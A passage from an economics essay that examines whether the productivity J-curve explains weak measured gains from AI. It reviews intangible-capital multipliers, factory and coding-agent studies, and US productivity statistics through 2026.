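They had no similar company-level data for computers and software, so they borrowed a multiplier of 10 from earlier studies. Their main source, *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002), associated each dollar of computer capital with roughly $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the plausible range runs from about $4 to $20. *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* (Brynjolfsson and Yang) had earlier found up to $10 of market value per dollar of computer capital,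 using eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms. A multiplier of 10 means firms build $9 of hidden capital for every dollar of software or hardware they buy.

The calculation also needed a growth rate for the hidden stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that it grew as fast as measured capital, which simplifies true TFP growth to:

true TFP growth = (1 − h) × a + h × (i − k)

where k is the growth rate of capital. Suppose hidden investment is 5% of true output and measured TFP grows by 1% a year. If hidden investment grows by 12% and capital by 3%, true TFP grows by 1.4%. If hidden investment slows to 4% growth, the two measures agree. A large amount of hidden investment therefore isn't enough to make official growth too low; the investment also has to be growing quickly.

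### What the estimates explain

Companies have invested heavily in R&D for decades at a fairly steady rate, so its uncounted outputs and inputs nearly cancel out. Adjusting for them lowered the level of American TFP by 1.6% at the end of 2017. The same adjustment for hardware raised it by 3.2% at the end of 2016. The adjustment for software, which firms were buying in fast-growing amounts, raised it by more than 12%.

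The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for hardware and software. If that is right, American firms had built trillions of dollars of assets that were missing from the national accounts.

It is tempting to conclude that hidden investment explains why productivity growth slowed after 2004. The 2018 working paper tested this idea, and the slowdown became larger:

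| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for intangibles | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The adjustment adds 0.57 points a year before the slowdown and 0.31 points after it began. To remove the slowdown, it would have to add 1.8 points a year in the later period, almost six times as much.

The timing also weakens the case for using the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures. The understatement of growth linked to software peaked at about 1.25 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, when official productivity growth was strong, and was close to zero in 2010, when official growth was weak. Slow official growth is therefore not a sign that a country is in the dip of a J-curve.

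### How much depends on the multiplier

The 15.9% figure depends on investors having priced companies correctly. Suppose a company has $100 million of ordinary assets and $10 million of computers, and investors value it at $200 million. Subtracting the ordinary assets leaves $100 million for the computers and whatever accompanies them. The multiplier is 10, and the company appears to have $90 million of hidden capital.

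If a stock market boom then raises the company's value to $300 million although nothing inside it has changed, the multiplier doubles to 20 and the hidden capital rises to $190 million. If a crash then cuts the value to $120 million, the multiplier falls to 2 and the hidden capital to $10 million. Because computers are a small part of the company's assets, modest pricing errors cause very large errors in the multiplier. The actual method compares many companies, so a boom distorts the result mainly when it raises the share prices of companies that own a lot of computers more than those of other companies, as the dot-com boom probably did.

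Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, gave the example of Yahoo, whose intangibles by this method were worth more than $100 billion in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. He also pointed out that the method is circular, because it relies on investors to reveal the value of intangibles that they find extremely hard to value themselves.

Cummins replaced share prices with values based on analysts' profit forecasts. He studied 253 large American companies between 1991 and 1997, whose average stock market value was about 70% higher than the value implied by the forecasts. His preferred estimate was that a dollar of information technology went with $1.72 of company value. Using forecasts does not explain most of the gap between this and the other economists' $10, because even his simplest comparison using share prices gave only about $3, or $2 after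 he subtracted companies' cash and other net current assets. He could not find out why his results were so much lower because he did not have the other economists' data.

He had another reason to doubt the larger figure. In an earlier version of their work, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had added a direct measure of how companies organised themselves. If the high value of computers reflected organisational capital, adding that measure should have lowered the value considerably, but the value hardly changed.

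The size of the adjustment is roughly proportional to the hidden dollars per recorded dollar. Using Cummins's estimate of 0.72 instead of 9 would shrink the 15.9% to between 1% and 2%. His estimate may be too low, because his method removes permanent differences between companies, some of which are intangibles. He described Dell as worth more than Hewlett-Packard partly because it had a better way of using the same kinds of computers. There is much better evidence that hidden investment exists than there is for any estimate of its size.

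The economists also held the multiplier for software and hardware constant over several decades, and they acknowledged that a higher multiplier in recent years would mean a larger understatement. Their R&D multiplier varied substantially from year to year, which gives reason to doubt that the software and hardware multiplier was constant. Letting it follow share prices would not necessarily help, because the method would then treat a stock market boom as a surge in hidden investment and a crash as a collapse.

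Another difficulty is that the method assumes intangibles accompany measured capital. It therefore misses firms that reorganise without buying anything, and credits hidden capital to firms that buy software but never change how they work. It also assumes that hidden capital grows only as fast as measured capital, which is least plausible for new technologies. Software investment grew much faster than other investment, so the hidden capital that came with it probably did too. If so, the calculation left out some of the hidden capital that firms used as an input, and its estimate of true TFP is too high.

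These problems would be worse for AI. Investors bid up companies' shares partly because they expect AI to be very profitable. An estimate of AI-related intangibles based on share prices would count those expectations as capital, so a high estimate could not be independent evidence that the expectations were justified.

### The calculation for AI in 2017

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson originally developed the J-curve to make sense of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), they considered four reasons why productivity growth might be slow while AI was improving quickly. Hopes for AI could be false, or official statistics could be missing its benefits. A few companies could be taking most of the gains and wasting resources fighting over them. Or firms could need a long time to install the technology and reorganise around it. They found the last explanation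 most convincing but thought the others might play some part.

They were optimistic for two main reasons. American productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next, so a slow decade is only weak evidence that the next will be slow too. They also thought that AI applications already in development could noticeably raise productivity. If self-driving vehicles reduced the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, for instance, labour productivity would rise by 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.17 percentage points a year from a single use of AI.

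In the 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked whether hidden AI investment could already be holding down measured growth. American GDP grew 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17% a year in 2010–2017. In the 2017 economy, that 0.55-point difference was worth about $107 billion. An outside estimate put corporate investment in AI at $26–39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount to fill the gap. They called this "not implausible", since the multiplier they had borrowed for computers was higher.

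That calculation gives the amount of hidden AI investment needed to explain the shortfall, not an estimate of how much there was. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, a summary for general readers, blurred the difference by reporting that AI intangibles "may have accounted for" the missing 0.55%.

The calculation also makes the requirement look easier to meet than it is. As in the process redesign example, constant hidden investment reduces measured growth only in the year it begins. To cut growth by 0.55 points in 2017 alone, hidden investment would have had to be $107 billion higher than in 2016. To do so every year from 2010 to 2017, it would have had to rise to more than $800 billion, over 20 times the measured investment in AI. The economists accepted that AI probably explained little of the shortfall before 2017.

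### Why a J-curve does not explain low AI revenue

The J-curve describes errors in measured productivity, and the model has no term for what sellers of a technology earn. In the example with process redesign, measured output falls to 98 however much the sellers earn.

The J-curve is even harder to use as an explanation for low revenue because of how the economists estimated hidden investment. They treated it as a multiple of what firms spend on the technology, so the dip is deepest when purchases are growing fastest. Software's dip was deepest in the late 1990s, when firms were rapidly buying more of it. By the same method, a technology that hardly anyone buys would cause almost no dip. So anyone who thinks a deep J-curve is hiding AI's productivity gains should expect AI companies to have large and fast-growing sales.

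The J-curve can explain low AI revenue only if firms also put off buying AI until they are ready to use it. Such delays sometimes happen. In a 2019 essay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that online shopping made up only 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was still approaching 10% almost two decades later. Most of the sales had to wait until retailers built a new distribution system and customers changed their habits. But the essay also described companies that bought large business-planning systems and spent several times the price on training and redesigning their work. Their suppliers did not have to wait for the reorganisation to finish before getting paid. AI could follow either pattern, and the J-curve gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

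The model also assumes that hidden investment is worth what it costs, at least on average. Suppose the redesign in the example had been useless. Measured output would have been 98 for five years, then risen about 2% to 100 when firms gave up. Year 1 would have looked the same as in the successful case. A dip does not predict a payoff, and even a rebound can mean only that firms have stopped wasting money.

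*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) overlooks this possibility. It offers the J-curve as the "definitive answer" to why firms have not yet seen a return on AI, saying that the return exists but comes late. The model assumes the return exists, so it cannot be evidence for it. The 2019 essay, by contrast, warned that there was "no assurance" that firms' adjustments would succeed and cited evidence that most transformations on this scale fail.

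Syverson argues that AI could be having an effect even if it were widely used and measured growth stayed slow. He is right, but growth would also be slow if AI were useless. He thinks it is too early to know with much precision where the economy is on AI's J-curve, whereas Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that the upturn had begun. The national figures alone are unlikely to settle the question soon.

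## Evidence from firms using AI and from national statistics

If AI pays off slowly because firms must reorganise around it, adopters should do worse at first and better later, and the early decline should be smallest at firms with the least to reorganise. Economists can look for this pattern in the records of individual firms, without inferring hidden investment from share prices.

### American factories before language models

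The most detailed test is in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson. They worked with the US Census Bureau to ask factory managers about AI in 2021, and linked the answers to official records of each plant's output, workforce and equipment. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and tracked the surviving firms' growth until 2021.

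The AI studied was mostly machine vision, software that predicts equipment failures, and AI-enabled robots. All of it came before ChatGPT, so the results are only indirect evidence about today's language models. Only about 23% of plants used any AI in 2021, even under a broad definition.

The economists combined the managers' answers into an index of AI use. They estimated how productivity differed when a plant or firm scored one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

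| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise, 2021 | about 44% lower |

These numbers depend heavily on which plants chose to adopt AI. Before the economists adjusted for other differences, plants that used more AI produced more. The advantage disappeared once they accounted for size and industry, and became a disadvantage once they also accounted for management, workforce and equipment. Large, well-run plants were more likely to adopt AI and would have done well anyway.

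The 44% figure comes from an attempt to remove any remaining selection. To isolate AI's effect, McElheran and colleagues used whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. They assumed that this answer was related to a plant's productivity only through its use of AI. The estimate applies to plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitised than average and less likely to share a site with headquarters, so they were probably badly placed to benefit.

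Even for them, 44% is hard to believe. Plants that reported no shortage of expertise used about 8% more AI. If that means 0.08 of a standard deviation, the method takes a productivity gap of roughly 5% between the two groups of plants and multiplies it by about twelve. It also multiplies any part of the gap that has another cause. For example, managers who know little about AI might not realise that they lack expertise, and might also run less productive plants. The economists found some evidence against such explanations. In small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where reporting no shortage did not predict AI use, it did not predict productivity either.

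In an April 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues put the loss at about 60 percentage points and called it causal. In the December version, they say they are not aiming for a definitive causal estimate. The two figures probably reflect much the same result, since a change of −0.587 in the logarithm of productivity looks like a 59% fall but is a 44% fall. The smaller losses of 1–2%, which come from two different datasets, are more credible.

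### Which factories recovered

Among firms that survived until 2021, those that had used AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity. Using one standard deviation more AI was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years.

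Counting only surviving firms can overstate the benefits of a technology. Suppose 100 equally large firms adopt AI, ten of them close, and the other 90 each increase their output by 10%. The output of the original 100 has then fallen by 1%, even though every survivor has grown. This would not matter if adopters and non-adopters failed at the same rate for similar reasons, but a costly adjustment to AI might close a struggling firm.

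A firm's age made a large difference. Older firms lost more at first and gained less afterwards, while the youngest firms seem to have gained from the start. The average therefore dips and recovers partly because it mixes different kinds of firms, and many individual firms may never have followed a J-curve. The economists could not tell when the gains overtook the losses because they did not know the exact year each firm adopted AI.

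The early losses look like real disruption and not just uncounted investment, because these plants accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants abandoned management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimated that abandoning these routines accounted for roughly half of older plants' productivity loss. They also found that other plants in the same company became more productive even if they did not use AI, so losses at the adopting plants may overstate the loss to the company.

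This is good evidence that reorganisation matters, because young and old firms could buy the same generation of AI, but it is weaker evidence that the need to reorganise was the main barrier to using AI. Among managers who explained what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% named cost and 28% had difficulty finding a use for it, compared with 12% who named a lack of expertise. Those who had difficulty finding a use may have overlooked one, or AI may not have been useful to them. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, also found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, and they took this as a sign that organisational readiness was a key barrier.

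### Coding agents and the review queue

Programmers need much less new equipment than factories do, so software companies should be among the quickest to benefit from language models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from a company that helps managers track their engineering teams. The records covered about 700,000 workers and included the code they wrote, the tasks they finished and the meetings they attended.

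The economists compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argued that the timing was partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others. They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, and agents, which can carry out longer tasks partly on their own.

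| Increase after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% | 30% |
| Saved changes to code | 9% | 20% |
| Submissions for review | 5% | 23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in saved changes was. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed rose slightly, by amounts that could easily be chance, and for agents the economists could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no evidence that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

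Much of the extra code got stuck in review, where other engineers check it before the company uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision.

Suppose a team writes 100 updates a week and can review at most 105. If agents raise the number written to 123, the team can still finish only 105, so output rises by 5%. If each update also takes 10% longer to check, the team can review only about 95, and output falls below the original 100.

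People who blame slow adoption can point to the first problem. The team could move engineers from writing to reviewing, automate more tests, or stop requiring a second person to approve trivial changes. Until it does, better tools for writing code won't help much. Factory owners had the same difficulty when they attached an electric motor to their old shafts and belts.

The second problem suggests that the AI isn't good enough. Firms also review code written by people, so the need for review is little evidence that the AI's code is worse. But if a larger share of submissions needs revision, worse code may cause part of the delay, and the remedy would be a better model. The evidence for this is inconclusive. Lines of code rose more than submissions did, so the average submission grew by about 6%, and longer submissions would attract more comments even if the quality were the same.

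Chen and Stratton allow for both effects in their model, but their comparison of adopters with non-adopters cannot fully separate them. Tracking review times before and after a firm switches to a better AI model, without changing its procedures, would help. An immediate fall would suggest that the old AI model was the problem. If review times fell gradually while the firm kept the same AI model, its engineers were probably learning to work with it.

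### Hours saved and money spent

Surveys suggest much larger gains than these records do. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, 42% of whom reported that regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. If all respondents worked 40 hours a week and the other 58% saved no time, that would be 8.4% of respondents' total hours. Most of those who saved time had received little or no guidance on how to use that time, and half were not spending it on more strategic work.

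Such answers are useful for learning how people use AI and what they believe about it. They are much less reliable for measuring productivity, because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may not notice the work that their faster drafts create for colleagues. An hour saved also adds nothing to output if the employee doesn't use it productively. Executives' reports of no effect are also weak evidence, since many companies have no good measure of office workers' productivity before or after they adopt AI.

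Rogelberg also describes what looks like a J-curve at Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI to process insurance claims. It paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, which made the work three times as expensive as doing it by hand. Staff numbers fell only from 44 to 39. The division's productivity eventually tripled, although Peter Cappelli, the management professor who led the case study, said it took "a hell of a long time".

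Ricoh's AI fees came to $2.4 million a year, or about $55,000 for each of the original 44 employees. It was paying this while AI still looked like a bad investment, so the sellers earned substantial revenue even though productivity gains were slow. We can't infer from one success how many companies paid similar sums and got nothing back.

### Brynjolfsson's harvest

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's benefits had begun to appear in national statistics. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Revised figures had lowered the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was moving from an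 investment phase into a "harvest phase", but said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it.

He was right that the job revisions would raise measured productivity. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. But fourth-quarter productivity growth was disappointing. The bureau first estimated it at an annual rate of 2.8%, then cut the estimate to 1.8%. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports that business output grew at a rate of only 1.5% that quarter and that average productivity was 2.1% higher in 2025 than in 2024.

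That is one and a half times the ten-year average Brynjolfsson used, but slower than the year before. A summary of the March release in CME Group's *US* puts growth in 2024 at 3.0%. The figures for the year to the third quarter of 2026 and for the longer periods come from Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Period | Growth in American labour productivity per year |
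|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but it has not accelerated since Brynjolfsson said the J-curve's harvest phase had begun. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 2.1% in the second. Over the year to the third quarter, AI revenue rose sharply while productivity grew slightly more slowly than its average since 2019.

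The timing of the recent acceleration in US productivity also counts against AI as its cause. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when firms had barely begun to use it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity was small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They still thought large and lasting productivity gains were likely.

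The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raised another possibility, that spending on data centres was driving growth. This would explain higher GDP more easily than higher productivity, because building a data centre adds to hours worked as well as output. Building one raises output per hour in the short run only if the work is more productive than average. The article also noted that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

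Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was more doubtful than Brynjolfsson. In February he echoed Solow, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and said that a J-curve might or might not explain this. By July he leaned towards slow adoption as the explanation. Rogelberg reports that Slok saw gains only at technology companies and blamed regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures. As evidence, Slok cited profit margins, which had risen from about 15% to 25% since early 2023 at seven giant technology companies but stayed at around 10% at the rest of the S&P 500.

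Profit margins are a poor measure of what users gain from AI. Several of the seven companies sell AI or the chips and computing power it needs, so their margins partly reflect what customers pay for AI. Competition can also force companies that use AI to pass their gains on through lower prices, so a company could become much more productive and still earn the same margin.

The national figures are too noisy to reveal a modest effect. The revision of fourth-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 2.8% to 1.8% lowered the estimated level of productivity by about 0.25%. If AI were adding a quarter of a percentage point a year, that revision would be as large as its annual contribution. Even a clear acceleration would not identify AI as the cause, and weak growth could equally reflect slow adoption or limited capability. On the timetable Peng derived from the computer era, visible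 gains would not arrive until about 2030.

### New firms against old ones

A better test would compare new firms built around AI with established firms that adopt the same models. New firms have no old procedures to dismantle, so if the need to reorganise delays the benefits of AI, they should get much more out of it than established firms do.

They would also need a comparison group, because new firms differ from old ones in many ways unrelated to AI. Suppose new firms built around AI produce 40% more per worker than other new firms in the same business, while established firms that use AI produce only 5% more than established firms that don't. Both groups use the same models, so the models' capabilities can't explain the difference of 35 percentage points. That difference would suggest that established firms could gain far more by reorganising. If the advantage were 5% in both cases, old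 procedures would probably not be the main obstacle.

A small advantage in both cases would still not prove that the models were weak. A licensing rule that requires a doctor's signature applies to new clinics as well as old hospitals, and a start-up cannot make its customers change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor think such barriers matter a great deal. The comparison would therefore be most informative in fields with few legal restrictions, such as software, where weak results from new firms would more likely be due to the AI itself.

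Comparisons involving AI start-ups are also skewed because people start AI companies where they expect AI to work well, and the ones that fail drop out of the data. A fair comparison would start with all the firms founded in a given year, match them by type of product, and keep counting the ones that closed. The closest evidence is the factory data, in which younger firms did better with the same generation of AI, but those firms had not necessarily been designed around it. Amodei has said that start-ups adopt Claude Code months before large companies, but they may not get more out of it.
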